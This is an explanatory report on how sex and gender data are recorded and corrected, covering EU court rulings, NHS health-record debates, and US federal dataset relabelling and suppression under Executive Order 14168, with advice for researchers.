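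The company could still have argued that it had a legitimate interest in personal greetings. The court held that this argument would fail if the company didn't tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it processed more data than was strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweighed the interest, in particular because of a risk of discrimination over gender identity. In July 2025 France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the ruling and decided that giving a title must be optional (*SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional*).

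The ruling concerned a company that wanted customers' titles for marketing, and it doesn't ban titles or require a third one. The courts accepted that the company may need to know gender for sleeping compartments reserved for women travelling alone, but not that this justified asking everyone who buys a ticket. A researcher with a real question about gender has a much stronger case for collecting the data than SNCF Connect had. Researchers can still use the judges' general test, under which collecting data isn't necessary if another method would serve the purpose just as well and intrude less. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights reproduces the relevant passage in *CJEU Case C-394/23 / Judgment*.

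### The EU ruling on correcting a register

The *Deldits* case concerns an Iranian refugee to whom Hungary granted protection in 2014 because he was trans. The decision relied on medical certificates stating that he was born female and had a male gender identity. The asylum office nevertheless registered him as female, and in 2022 it refused to correct the entry because he had not proved that he had had surgery.

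The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in March 2025 that a public authority must correct inaccurate data on gender identity. The authority may ask for reasonable evidence, such as a medical certificate, but never for proof of surgery. A country also cannot refuse a correction because its law has no procedure for recognising a change of gender, as was the case in Hungary.

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *GDPR and transgender identity* (2025), whether a gender entry is inaccurate depends on why the authority collected the data. If the purpose was to identify the refugee, the entry would appear to refer to the gender he lives in. The court left it to the Hungarian judges to establish the purpose. Under this test, a field headed "sex recorded at birth", kept for a purpose that needs it, is accurate if it matches the birth record, so the ruling does not give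 people a right to change every M or F recorded about them.

Hungary's supreme court ruled against a trans woman who had asked to change "male" to "female" under "sex" in the national register of personal data and addresses (Szabó, 2026, *Clash between gender data vs Hungarian personal data register*). The judges reasoned that the register copies its entries from the birth registry, so it records sex at birth and contains no error.

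Szabó, who advised the claimant's lawyer, replies that officials use this register to identify people in daily life, whatever the origin of its entries. His argument is stronger under the EU court's own test, because a field's purpose matters more than the source of its entries. An official who sees "male" in a woman's entry may doubt that she is the right person. The Hungarian judges had a stronger reason to want the state to keep a record of sex at birth, but the birth registry already does that. Szabó also suggests adding a field to the register if one entry can't serve both purposes.

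A later ruling, from March 2026, goes further for some people. It concerned a Bulgarian trans woman living in Italy whose birth certificate Bulgaria had refused to amend. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-43/24* (2026) holds that a country may not bar such changes for citizens who have used their right to live elsewhere in the EU, because mismatched documents hinder travel and work. The reasoning is based on free movement, so it doesn't automatically help a Bulgarian who has never left Bulgaria.

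Researchers can apply the same test of purpose to their own files. If an interviewer typed M for someone who said "woman", the entry is wrong and the researcher should fix it. If a participant answered "woman" in 2019 and came out as a man in 2024, the 2019 entry still correctly records that year's answer, and a follow-up survey should add a new value without overwriting the old one. EU countries are allowed to limit the right to correction for research, and the right doesn't cover truly anonymous data, because nobody can tell which row belongs to the person asking. Once other people have downloaded a file, a correction reaches them only if the publisher numbers its versions and announces changes.

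### Correcting health records without losing sex

The conflict between the right to correct an entry and the case for preserving it is sharpest in health records. An adult patient of the National Health Service (NHS) in England can have the gender marker on their record changed and either keep their NHS number, which links their records, or get a new one. If the number changes, staff transfer the clinical information to a new record but should leave out anything about the patient's previous identity, according to Primary Care Support England's *Gender reassignment*.

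Sullivan wants the NHS to stop issuing both new numbers and changed gender markers. She argues that with either change, the record of a patient's sex is lost, which puts the patient at risk in clinical care and screening. She also argues that the changes make it impossible for researchers to follow people for the rest of their lives after they transition. The argument about research is strong, because if a man's record begins at 30 under a new number, nobody can study whether treatment he had at 20 affected his heart at 60.

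The argument is strongest for children, who may have had no say. In one of the review's examples, reported by The Independent, a mother asked a family doctor to change her baby's gender and NHS number when the child was a few weeks old, and the doctor agreed. Eight days after the review came out, NHS England announced in *Sullivan review* (2025), a letter to health staff, that the health secretary had ordered a change to the process for under-18s.

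Preventing adults from changing their marker would fix some errors and cause others. A trans man with an F on his record would get his screening invitations, but perhaps also the wrong laboratory range and the wrong title. Mermaids, a charity for trans young people, supports better recording of the body parts that affect clinical risk. But it objects that a single male/female marker oversimplifies, and that objection applies equally to a marker that patients can change.

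Storing several facts separately meets most of the concerns on both sides.

| Field | When it should change | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Name and title | When the patient asks | Everyone who deals with the patient |
| Gender identity | When the patient asks | Some clinicians; analysts |
| Sex recorded at birth | Only to correct a mistake | Screening software; some clinicians and researchers |
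| Organs and hormone treatment | After surgery or a change of treatment | Clinicians, laboratories and screening software |

Sullivan accepts part of this scheme. She suspects that some organisations change data on sex only because they want to address people correctly, and recommends storing forms of address separately. Under the *Deldits* test, a hospital would have good grounds to refuse a patient's request to change sex recorded at birth if it kept that information in its own field for a medical purpose, but not if its only field were headed "gender" and staff used it to greet people. *Deldits* is a 2025 EU ruling and doesn't bind British courts, but Britain's data protection law also requires accuracy and includes a right to correction.

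The NHS has begun to move this way. In April 2026 "sex at birth" became mandatory in the standard that determines which data health providers share, according to The Christian Institute's *NHS embeds biological sex in core data*. The institute, a campaign group, reports that Sullivan welcomed the change as a step forward for patient safety. TransActual's *NHS England is quietly changing how it records patient data* (2026), a statement by a trans campaign group, complains that the NHS didn't consult the patients concerned. It predicts worse care for trans people, many of whom already avoid doctors because of how they have been treated.

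A hospital with a compulsory field for sex can also keep one for gender, so much depends on which value staff see on their screens. The prediction of worse care is plausible if every receptionist can see a trans woman's sex at birth on her record, but much less plausible if screening software reads the field in the background and only staff who need it can open it. A secure table linking old and new NHS numbers would also let researchers follow patients without displaying their sex or former names.

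None of this recovers the original markers that earlier changes removed. The NHS can't tell from a changed marker alone what it was before, and guessing from the patient's name would be as unreliable here as elsewhere. It would have to ask patients, explain why, and record "unknown" for those who decline.

### Executive Order 14168 and the altered US datasets

Governments can also change how everyone's gender is recorded. Executive Order 14168, which President Donald Trump signed on 20 January 2025, requires US federal agencies to recognise only two sexes, male and female. It defines them by the type of reproductive cell each produces. Agency forms that ask for sex must offer only those two answers and must not ask for gender identity.

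The order gives two main reasons for its policy. It argues that letting males identify as women harms women by opening shelters, showers and other single-sex spaces to males. It also presents the policy as a matter of truth, on which it says science and trust in government depend.

Agencies soon began removing and relabelling data. *Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government* found that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down 203 of its 1,519 online datasets between 21 January and 11 February 2025. One of them, on deaths from heart disease by county, came back after ten days with "gender" changed to "sex".

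Many other datasets changed without disappearing. Freilich and Kesselheim (2025), in *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government*, a study in *The Lancet*, compared federal health datasets with archived copies. A forum post for users of federal data, *July 3 Article in the Lancet* (2025), quotes their counts:

| Finding | Datasets |
|---|---|
| Compared with an archived copy | 232 |
| Substantially altered | 114 (49% of those compared) |
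| "Gender" changed to "sex" | 106 (93% of those altered) |
| Change logged or otherwise indicated | 15 (13% of those altered) |

One of the altered datasets covers veterans' use of health care in 2021. It had not changed since the Department of Veterans Affairs published it in 2022. On 5 March 2025, someone renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same change to the title and description. The dataset's change log was still empty on 1 May. Freilich and Kesselheim note that the agencies have not explained the edits, which could be meant to comply with a presidential directive to remove messages promoting "gender ideology".

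Changing a column's heading doesn't change the answers in it. If a trans woman told the department that her gender was female, her F was correct under "gender" and became false under "sex" as the order defines it. If the column had always held sex at birth, the new heading is an improvement. Readers can't tell which is true unless they find the original question, and without a log of the change they may not know to look for it.

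The edits will barely change most results, but they harm research on trans people and reduce confidence in the data. Someone who discovers an unannounced edit to one column has reason to question the others. The edits also fall short of the standards set by people who prioritize recording sex. Sullivan, for example, wants a clear audit trail for every field and an explanation of any change in how a dataset defines sex. The administration shares her view of sex and could have met both conditions by adding a sentence to each log.

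#### The school survey of September 2026

The Education Department went beyond relabelling and suppressed gender identity data. Its Civil Rights Data Collection covers nearly every public school in the country, and the 2023–24 survey included "nonbinary" alongside male and female. The survey went out to schools a month before Trump took office. When the department published the results in September 2026, every column on gender identity contained a code meaning "Suppressed in Compliance with Executive Order", according to an Associated Press analysis carried by AsiaOne (*Trump administration scrubs data on gender-based bullying from school civil rights survey*, 2026).

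The department also withheld the number of allegations of harassment over gender identity and data on whether school districts had written policies against such harassment. It said more data would follow in the coming weeks and that it was returning its civil rights office to its "statutory mandate".

Seth Galanter, a former lawyer in that office, objected that nobody can now tell what these pupils experience at school, either locally or nationally. Lauren Bouton of the Williams Institute, a research centre on LGBTQ+ law and policy, said that officials could have used the figures to find schools with a bullying problem and require them to act. Her institute has counted about 360 cases in which the administration removed information on sexual orientation or gender identity from federal data collections.

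The missing figures could not have given reliable national rates, because only districts that already recorded nonbinary pupils had to report them. About 1,800 of more than 13,000 districts did so in the previous collection, and they are probably not typical. Some schools would also have had so few nonbinary pupils that publishing the number might identify them. That risk would justify hiding only the small numbers, which the department could have done for any group, and it is not the reason given in the code.

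The order's definition of sex gives a reason to remove "nonbinary" from a column headed "sex", but much less reason to withhold reports of harassment. A school doesn't need to take a position on what sex or gender is to record that pupils attacked a boy because they thought he was trans, and an official who believes there are only two sexes still needs to know about the attack.

Researchers can limit the damage from such removals. PsyPost's *Secret changes to major U.S. health datasets raise alarms* lists safeguards that Freilich and Kesselheim suggest, including private copies of public files, spot checks against archived versions, and repositories outside the United States. The simplest is to save each dataset, with its questionnaire and notes, on the day of the analysis and to state the download date in the paper.
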